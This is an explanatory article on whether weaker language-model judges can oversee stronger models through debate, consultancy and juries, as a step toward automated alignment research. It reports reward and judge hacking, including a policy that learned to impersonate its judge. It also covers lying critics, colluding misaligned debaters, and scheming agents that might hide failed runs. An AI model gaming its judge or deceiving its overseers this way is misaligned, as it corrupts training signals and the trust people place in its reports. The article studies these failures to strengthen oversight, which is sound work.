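# Weak language-model judges of stronger models: can they support the safe automation of alignment research?

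## What does it mean for a weak model to judge a stronger one, and why would alignment research need it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs. Alignment research is the effort to make these systems do what their developers and users intend. Scalable oversight is the branch of alignment research that develops methods meant to let a weaker supervisor give accurate feedback to a more capable AI system.

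Some of these methods use a weaker language model, the judge, to supervise a stronger one. The judge reads what the stronger model has written and decides whether it is right. The stronger model is called the judged model, or the policy while it is in training. A judge may be useful even if it could not have produced the answer itself, just as a person can sometimes follow a proof they would never have found.

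Alignment research needs such judges because developers want AI systems to do more of the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the bottleneck could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. Agents can run many experiments cheaply, but a person or a model has to decide which results to believe.

### How feedback becomes a reward

After a model has learned from text, developers adjust its behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare candidate responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026,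 *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

This works well as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human rater could reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

The raters would still give ratings that shape the model, though. Suppose a rater cannot tell a correct proof from a wrong one but likes confident prose, and approves nine in ten confident proofs and six in ten hesitant ones, whether or not they are correct. If the model gets a reward of 1 for each approval and 0 otherwise, sounding confident raises its average reward from 0.6 to 0.9, while being correct has no effect. Training therefore makes the model sound more confident.

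Human judges have preferences of this kind. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The devices shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whichever suspect that side accused. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six language-model judges, so the figure is for devices already selected as likely to work.

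Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model as the rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge votes eight times on each answer to a mathematics problem, and if six votes favour the answer, the reward is 0.75. In a blog post about the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give two reasons why developers would accept an AI judge. The first is that some tasks are fuzzy, meaning they lack clear evaluation criteria. Writing maintainable code is fuzzy, whereas writing code that passes its tests is crisp, meaning success can be clearly verified, in this case by a program. The second is that one attempt by an AI agent at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), too many for a person to read and score quickly.

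An AI judge has biases of its own, and they go straight into the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's bias consistently favours the same features, so a model can learn to supply them, whereas noise is random and pushes training in no particular direction. Exploiting errors in a reward is called reward hacking. Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking in which the policy learns to exploit a judge's errors instead of producing correct outputs. For example, one policy that Kenton and colleagues trained against a lone judge began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge.

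### Judging alone, consultancy and debate

In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads a question and an answer and gives a verdict. Researchers have also tried giving the judge help from models as strong as the one that produced the answer.

In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer without an opponent, and the judge may ask it questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) assigned the consultant the correct answer in half of the runs and the wrong one in the other half, to imitate a worst case of RLHF in which the rater cannot tell the two apart. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses itself. This is closer to ordinary use, where a chatbot defends its own answer and the user has to decide whether to believe it.

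In debate, two strong models argue before the judge. Either they defend opposite answers, or one model, the proposer, offers a solution and the other, the critic, assesses or attacks it. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a proposer that earns a reward of *r* leaves its critic with 1 − *r*, so the critic gains by persuading the judge to reject the solution. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a judge that could not have found an error alone may recognise it once the critic points to it. Debate still depends on the judge recognising real errors, though, and a critic can also invent false ones.

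These differences in set-up affect how a comparison should be interpreted. Debate may look better than assigned consultancy partly because the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing debate with a consultancy that has no critic and never forces anyone to argue for a wrong answer.

### Testing a supervisor on questions it cannot answer

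To test whether any of this works, experimenters need questions that are too hard for the judge. They also need to know the correct answers, called the ground truth, and keep them hidden from the judge. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned a proposal by Ajeya Cotra into an experimental design that meets both needs. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people.

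Their example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed a lot of medical research, but also a lot of outdated or wrong material. A group of non-clinicians tries to get only sound advice from it without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They may question the model, compare its answers or set up a debate. Clinicians then grade the result. With a superhuman system, everyone would be in the non-clinicians' position, and nobody could do the grading.

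The first trial was simpler. Participants answered exam and reading-comprehension questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, and an existing answer key took the place of the experts. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The study had only five participants for each task, and the authors dropped one unusually strong participant from each group. It mostly showed that such experiments were feasible.

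Later studies often replace the non-experts with a weak language model and keep the answer key. This design can only cover questions that somebody has already answered, so any conclusion about questions that no human expert can answer is an extrapolation.

Studies that train a model often report their results as the performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced:

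PGR = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the score of a model trained on the ground truth. If the baseline is 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the result is 75%, the method has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 1 means the method matched the ceiling, 0 means it matched the baseline, and a negative value means it scored below the baseline.

PGR depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's own score. Kenton and colleagues (2026) use the best accuracy the policy reached when it trained with the judge alone, which was 72.6%. Training with debate reached 74.7%, a gain of 2.1 percentage points, and training on the ground truth reached 77.3%, so the PGR was about 0.45. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the same problems, and using that score as the baseline would raise the PGR to about 0.76 for the same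 result.

### A stand-in for people, or the supervisor itself

The weak model in these experiments can represent two things. In much of the work, it stands in for a human. Burns and colleagues wanted to study people supervising superhuman AI, which nobody could do directly, so they replaced the human supervisor with a weak model. Models are cheaper and faster than human participants, and researchers can run the same test with any pair of models on any task that has an answer key.

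Using weak models in place of human judges has known weaknesses. Burns and colleagues warn that small models may make different errors from the ones people will make, and that a strong model has already seen a lot of human-level work in its training text, so drawing out abilities at that level may be easier than drawing out superhuman ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both kinds of judge on disputes about little-known technologies. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the language-model judges showed no comparable gain. However, the study was designed so that about half of the people began with a false belief about the topic, whereas several of the models, when left to their own beliefs, were already right more than 80% of the time and had less room to improve.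 Even so, a result with model judges is weak evidence about human ones, and it could overstate or understate how well humans would judge.

Alternatively, the weak model may itself be the supervisor. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to provide the rewards for training the next generation. People would write the rules of the debate, audit samples of the outcome and revise the protocol, but they would not score the answers. On this view, an experiment with a weak model judging a stronger one is a small version of how supervision would work in practice, and it matters little whether humans would have judged the same way.

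Other problems replace those of the human analogy. Developers have to trust that the judge is aligned as well as competent. Two models from the same company may also share training data and therefore blind spots, in which case the judge is most likely to miss the errors that the policy is most likely to make. The capability gap between judge and policy may also be wider in a real training run than in the experiments, which have used fairly closely related models.

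### The judge's two jobs in automated research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) outlines the plan that these judges would serve. Many copies of one generation of AI, Agent N, work with human researchers on how to align the next, Agent N+1. Their combined evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be safe. The paper defines a safe model as one that is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to align Agent N+2. The plan assumes that the first agent is not scheming and relies on each increase in capability being small.

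In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner carried out a modest version of one such step. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to correct the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable successor.

A judge could reward the research agents during training, and it could check their finished research before anyone relies on it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a related distinction between oversight that produces training signals and a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

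In training, the judge gives many verdicts and no single one matters much, so occasional random mistakes are tolerable. A steady bias is a problem because the policy will learn to exploit it. The critic also doesn't have to be honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate, so a critic that lied did no harm as long as the proposer became more accurate.

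When the judge checks a finished piece of research, it gives one verdict, so no other verdicts offset an error. A lying critic can get a sound result rejected. Two debaters that are already misaligned could also collude to get a bad result accepted, a risk that Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge. But the judge can take its time, rerun code, ask for another experiment or consult a person. It helps to use a different judge from the one that gave the rewards, because an agent trained to satisfy one judge tends to write reports that judge approves.

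Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method makes a model less deceptive. A judge that receives only the report can check whether the argument is coherent and whether the numbers support the conclusion. With the code and the logs, it can also check whether the agent ran the experiment it describes, whether test questions leaked into the training data, and whether the agent left out runs that went badly. Chen and colleagues automated part of this. Their agents had to write a short paper on each method before seeing any results. One monitor then read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. The monitor that looked for shortcuts was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the research agents, so this was not a test of a weaker judge.

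If the report passes every check, it shows that the model gave fewer deceptive answers on a particular set of tests, but not whether the model has become more honest or has only learned how to answer that sort of test. The judge cannot settle this by rereading the report, because the report does not contain the evidence needed to decide. Experimenters can score a judge on mathematics problems against an answer key, but no one has a key for this report. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, noting that the benchmarks are proxies for how a model behaves in deployment and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

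## How accurate are weak judges when they hear a debate?

The simplest tests of debate use existing models as debaters, without further training. Researchers instruct the models to argue, then compare the judge's verdicts with an answer key. These tests measure how much debate helps a judge when the debaters have had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) recount that in earlier experiments, short debates between people did not make human judges significantly more accurate. Skilled human debaters later did improve judges' accuracy, but the benefit disappeared when researchers replaced them with GPT-4 in 2023.

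### Debates about a hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clearer success. It used two-choice questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text.

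Language-model judges who saw only the question and answers were right 48% of the time. Hearing a consultant argue for an assigned answer raised this to 54%, and hearing a debate raised it to 76%. Human judges scored 60% without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The human judges were also fairly well calibrated. When the researchers discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges had answered 94% of those correctly.

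The same study tested the premise that truth has an advantage in debate. The researchers made debaters more persuasive without training them, by sampling up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. The models had already gone through RLHF, which tends to favour honesty, so the debater assigned the wrong answer may have been worse at lying than a deceptive model would be.

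Hiding the story also makes debate look stronger than it may be elsewhere. Without help the judge scores 48%, about what guessing would give, so almost any true information about the story should raise its score. The debaters supply such information in quotations that the judge knows are genuine. Kenton and colleagues point out that in one of Khan and colleagues' comparisons, quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations and arguments together. Extra rounds of debate did not help either, which suggests that rebuttal, the part of debate that should expose errors, contributed little.

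Apart from not having the story, the judge was as capable as the debaters. When given the story, a language-model judge answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. The supervisor of a much stronger model could have every document and still fail to follow the reasoning. It would also rarely have a program that could check evidence as simply as by matching a quotation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its wrong answer was right.

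### When the judge sees what the debaters see

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of questions, including many where the judge has the same material as the debaters and is only worse at using it. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and made about five million calls to language models. In three sets, they hid the science-fiction stories, Wikipedia articles, or expert explanations of graduate-level science questions from the judge. Five "closed" sets had no article and covered school mathematics, formal logic, exam questions from many subjects, common misconceptions, and the same science questions without the explanations. The ninth set combined images with college-level questions.

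Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, the only one able to read images. The study compared six protocols:

- the judge answers alone, without the article;
- the judge answers alone, with the article (possible only where there is one);
- consultancy, with an assigned answer;
- debate, with assigned answers;
- open consultancy;
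- open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would give itself and its opponent takes the other.

For the open versions, the researchers reused the assigned runs in which a model happened to be defending the answer it gave when asked directly.

Debate produced more accurate verdicts than assigned consultancy on all three types of task. Whether it was better than letting the judge answer alone, without the article, depended on the task and the judge:

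| Judge | Hidden article | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the questions with images, the difference was again not significant (p = 0.11). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two protocols were equally good. Since four judges were tested on closed questions, a single p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence of a benefit. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 best represent a weak supervisor, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate gives those two judges a small advantage or none. Even on the hidden-article tasks, every judge did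 better when it read the article than when it heard a debate about it.

Changing the format made little difference. Judges did about as well after one round as after three, and worked examples did not help them. Asking them to reason step by step before the verdict either had no significant effect or made them less accurate. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' study and hardly visible on closed questions.

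The judges' own reasoning errors may partly explain these modest results. The researchers read 24 debates on closed questions that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had decided wrongly. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge had failed to use this information. A critic that finds the error is therefore not enough if the judge cannot tell a real error from a false claim of one. Training judges for this task might help, since developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge arguments, but this study did not train its judges.

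### Agreeing with the model is hard to beat

Assigned consultancy is easy to beat because a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50%. In open consultancy, the model chooses its own answer, as a chatbot does, and is usually right on questions of this difficulty. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-article questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the questions with images, so a judge who always agreed with it would get the same scores.

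An open consultant convinced the judges about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judges rejected wrong choices far more often, but they also rejected more right ones. Because right choices were much more common, overall accuracy did not improve. On hidden-article tasks, accuracy was higher with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was roughly as accurate with either protocol, while weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

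Judges with similar overall accuracy can differ in how many wrong answers they approve, which matters for training. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. One judge accepts 95% of its answers, right or wrong, so it gives about 81 correct verdicts and approves 15 wrong answers. A second judge, helped by a debate, accepts 85% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. It gives about 79 correct verdicts but approves only 8 wrong answers. If approval were used as a reward, the first judge would reinforce nearly all of the model's mistakes. This is why Kenton and colleagues see the open results as mildly encouraging for debate, although the second judge would also withhold reward from more correct answers.

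Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put people in a similar position. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban after talking to GPT-3.5. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions and the participants on 71%, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

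Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, in a format much like a one-round debate. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and the planned tests showed no significant benefit. However, the participants who had read the arguments were more accurate than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. This result was exploratory and needs repeating, but it matches the pattern Kenton and colleagues found with model judges.

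In the second study, 106 freelancers had more time and could use outside sources. They read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, while simply agreeing with GPT-4 would again have scored 75%. Ten other people who researched the questions without any AI help scored 73%.

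Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An answer to a hard question contains many claims, and someone who expects the answer to be right may treat support for any one claim as support for the conclusion. A reviewer who already knows the conclusion of an AI system's research report could make the same mistake when checking it.

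Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the data from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people using a chatbot outscored both the chatbot alone and unaided people. On factual exam questions, participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain may therefore have come from participants relying on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusting the chatbot when they didn't. This strategy requires no skill at evaluating arguments, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the judge knows.

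### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges may also have opinions about the question. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims were true, before and after a three-round exchange with GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a consultant assigned to a random side, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

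In the consultancy sessions, a single consultant often changed the participant's answer, and did so more often when arguing for the right one. In the 140 sessions where the participant began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% ended with the right answer. When the participant began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% did.

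Both belief groups gained about seven points from debate. The sceptics also gained five points from consultancy, so the difference between the two protocols was not significant for them. As in the hidden-story experiments, the debaters had source documents that the judges lacked, which may explain part of the gains.

Rahman and colleagues also used language models as judges. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the human judges. When the researchers gave it personas that matched the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs, it reached 78.5%. The debaters were also GPT-4o, so we can learn little about weak supervision from this result.

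### Do people gain more from debate than models do?

An October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues found a gain for people but not for most models. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. The questions covered ten subjects, including nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each subject, the researchers wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of specific statements that fitted them. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably reject the statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They collected 507 human decisions across five experiments and more than 75,000 decisions from models.

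Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate, and then answered the same question again (p = .028). Of these, 19 switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

These human results are less impressive than they first appear. The debate group started below 50% because the researchers had written the false statements to appeal to people with the false general belief. If all 92 people had tossed a coin for their second answer, their expected accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The final 57.6% is consistent with guessing, since the margin of error for such a small group is about ten points either way. The consultancy group started ten points higher, which left less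 room for an easy gain.

The models had much less room to improve. Without any instructions about what to believe, the five commercial ones were right on 85% to 93% of the questions before the debate, presumably because they had met most of the facts in training. It is therefore more informative to ask what share of each judge's wrong answers the debate corrected, and what share of its right answers it overturned. Both can be calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report:

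| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
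| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

On this measure, GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models responded to debate at least as well as people did, correcting a larger share of their errors and abandoning a smaller share of their right answers. If people had started at 85% accuracy and switched answers at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81%. This calculation is only illustrative, since people who knew more would probably be harder to mislead, but it shows that the same switching rates can produce a large gain or a loss, depending on the judge's initial accuracy.

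Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception among the commercial models. It switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often as people did and corrected only 18% of its errors. Its accuracy fell after debate, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = .068). It did no better with a consultant, when its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Every model made few initial errors, and some of those could be faults in the answer key because no subject expert checked the statements.

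To give the models more room to improve, Carro and colleagues told half of the judges to hold the true general belief and half the false one. Average accuracy before the debate fell to between 50% and 54%. Debate raised it by about ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, but made no significant difference to the other three. High starting accuracy therefore does not fully explain why debate fails to help some judges. However, an instructed belief differs from a sincere mistake. The judges were told to answer from an assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept to the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognise the better argument.

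The evidence against small models is stronger. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B were 68% to 74% accurate before a debate, so they had room to improve, but all three became less accurate after it. The decline was significant only for Gemma, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the problem was that the judges favored whichever argument came first, with little regard for its content. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%.

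The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Very small models are poor judges of debates about facts. Most of the difference between stronger models and people could come from what each already knew. A fairer test would use questions on which people and models start with similar accuracy, and would not instruct the models to believe anything.

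### Juries of judges

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. When three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their errors independently, a majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three judges each have accuracy *p* = 0.59 and make errors independently, their majority vote has an accuracy of about 0.63. The gain disappears if all three make the same errors, and if *p* is below 0.5 the majority does worse than a single judge.

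Carro and colleagues tested this with people by grouping participants who had read the same debate into threes and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65.3%. In the same experiments, individual participants were right about 59% of the time after the debate, so the majority's accuracy is close to what the formula predicts for independent judges.

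Discussing a debate did not significantly improve people's accuracy. In a separate experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant improvement.

The model panels had three or seven judges, each instructed to hold either the true or the false belief, with one side in the majority by one. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When three copies voted, accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, but the gain was not significant, and seven copies did not do significantly better than three. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels whose majority held the true belief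 sometimes abandoned the right answer or failed to agree.

Much of this was conformity. In panels of three copies of the same model that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right switched to a wrong answer somewhat more often than those who were wrong switched to the right one.

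Panels of different models did better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% with seven judges drawn from five models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% with seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority were also more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it. However, the judges in these panels also had different demographic personas, so either the models or the personas could be responsible. The researchers did not test simple voting among different models. The results for people suggest that it might work better than discussion.

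## How capable must the judge be, and how large a gap can it bridge?

A weak judge can fail in two ways. It may be unable to use the help it gets, even if the judged model is only slightly stronger. Or it may be competent in general but so far behind the judged model that it can no longer detect that model's errors. A developer can fix the first problem by choosing a better judge, but the second returns whenever the judged model improves.

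Debate experiments have given hints that a judge needs some minimum ability to benefit from debate. On closed questions in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, debate helped only GPT-3.5, which was neither the weakest nor the strongest of the four judges.

### The least a judge must be able to do

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, looked more directly for the minimum capability a judge needs. In their version of debate, the critic is as strong as the proposer and decides for itself whether to agree with the proposer's solution. The two exchange rebuttals, and a weaker judge then rules on whether the solution is correct. The judge can read the whole problem, so the debaters have no document that is hidden from it. The paper compares this form of debate with open consultancy.

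Because a judge can reach high accuracy just by agreeing with a model that is usually right, Elasky and colleagues use a different measure, macro-F1. It starts from two quantities. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of approved solutions that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

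Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". In the authors' example, a judge always agrees with a consultant who is right 60.8% of the time, so the judge's accuracy is also 60.8%. For the verdict "correct", its precision is 0.608 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.756. It never gives the verdict "incorrect", so its F1 for that verdict is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.378.

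The first results, from May 2026, covered five pairings of debaters and judge. Three worked on programming-contest problems, with hidden tests as the ground truth. The other two worked on ARC-AGI-2, logic puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Debate raised macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the three gains shrank from 14 points to about 7 when the researchers simplified the wording of the judge's instructions.

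Three pairings on competition mathematics were added in June, and the table gives macro-F1 for all eight. "Solution only" means that the judge reads only the proposed solution, and "solution and critique" means that it also reads the critic's opening speech but no rebuttals.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
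| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
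| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight as successes for debate: both logic pairings, the larger Qwen pairing on code and maths, and gpt-oss on maths. The two maths successes are weaker than the other three. In all three maths pairings, the consultant's explanations persuaded the judge to approve wrong answers, so the judge did worse than when it read the solution alone. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points but did no better than the solution alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate's gain on maths was about 15 points over consultancy but only 5 over the solution alone. The gains on logic and the larger Qwen pairing's gain on code hold against either baseline.

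Rebuttals did not help. In the pairings that benefited from debate in May, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals at least 94% of the time, and in the weakest maths pairing they seem to have done harm. This agrees with the earlier finding that one round of debate works about as well as three. If the aim is only to label one answer, a developer can ask for a single critique and skip the rebuttals. They might still matter in training, where debaters learn from them, but this experiment did not train any models.

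### Two conditions for using a critic

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions to explain why some judges benefited and others did not. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it.

In the two unsuccessful pairings from May, the critic was no better than the judge at this task, so its critiques could add little. These judges also often relied on the critique instead of checking the problem themselves. The researchers sampled correct verdicts and looked at whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, it had done so in 78% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge showed a similar drop.

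The debater model's advantage in recognising a correct solution over producing one did not predict which pairings would succeed, although this advantage is often the reason for hoping that weak supervision will work. It was present in all five pairings. Success depended on the critic's lead over the judge, which can disappear if the critic is too weak or the judge too strong. When the 122B model replaced the 35B Qwen judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy but stayed almost the same under debate, at 0.837, so the benefit of debate fell from 14 points to 3. Debate can therefore add little when the judge is strong enough to do without a critic, as well as when it is too weak to use one.

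Five pairings are few, though, and the researchers derived the conditions from the same results the conditions are meant to explain. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study does not show whether the failure of just one would prevent a gain. The gpt-oss judge counted as a failure on code and a success on maths, so if there is a minimum capability for judges, it depends on the task. The successes also do not show that debate can bridge a wide gap. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, is only one version older than the Opus 4.6 it was judging.

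The June update also raises doubts about how much checking the successful judges did. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The figures for gpt-oss were 0.903 and 0.564. Some of this drop is expected, since critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which are hard for the judge too. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, even though it was instructed to verify the solution for itself.

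In the successful May pairings, judges who had read the critique scored within three points of the critic's score, so a developer could have obtained labels of about the same quality by asking the critic directly. Developers use a weaker judge because they trust it more than the critic, which is as strong as the model under supervision. If the judge copies the critic, its verdicts are only as trustworthy as the critic is.

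Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, made a related objection in the comments on the post. Because the critic could agree with the proposer, he thought the set-up was less like an adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra machinery around it. He argued that scalable oversight research needs to test the adversarial case. The authors accepted the description. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they hope to train models under both cooperative and adversarial rules. Until then, their results show that some judges can use sincere help, but not whether those judges could resist a critic trying to mislead them.

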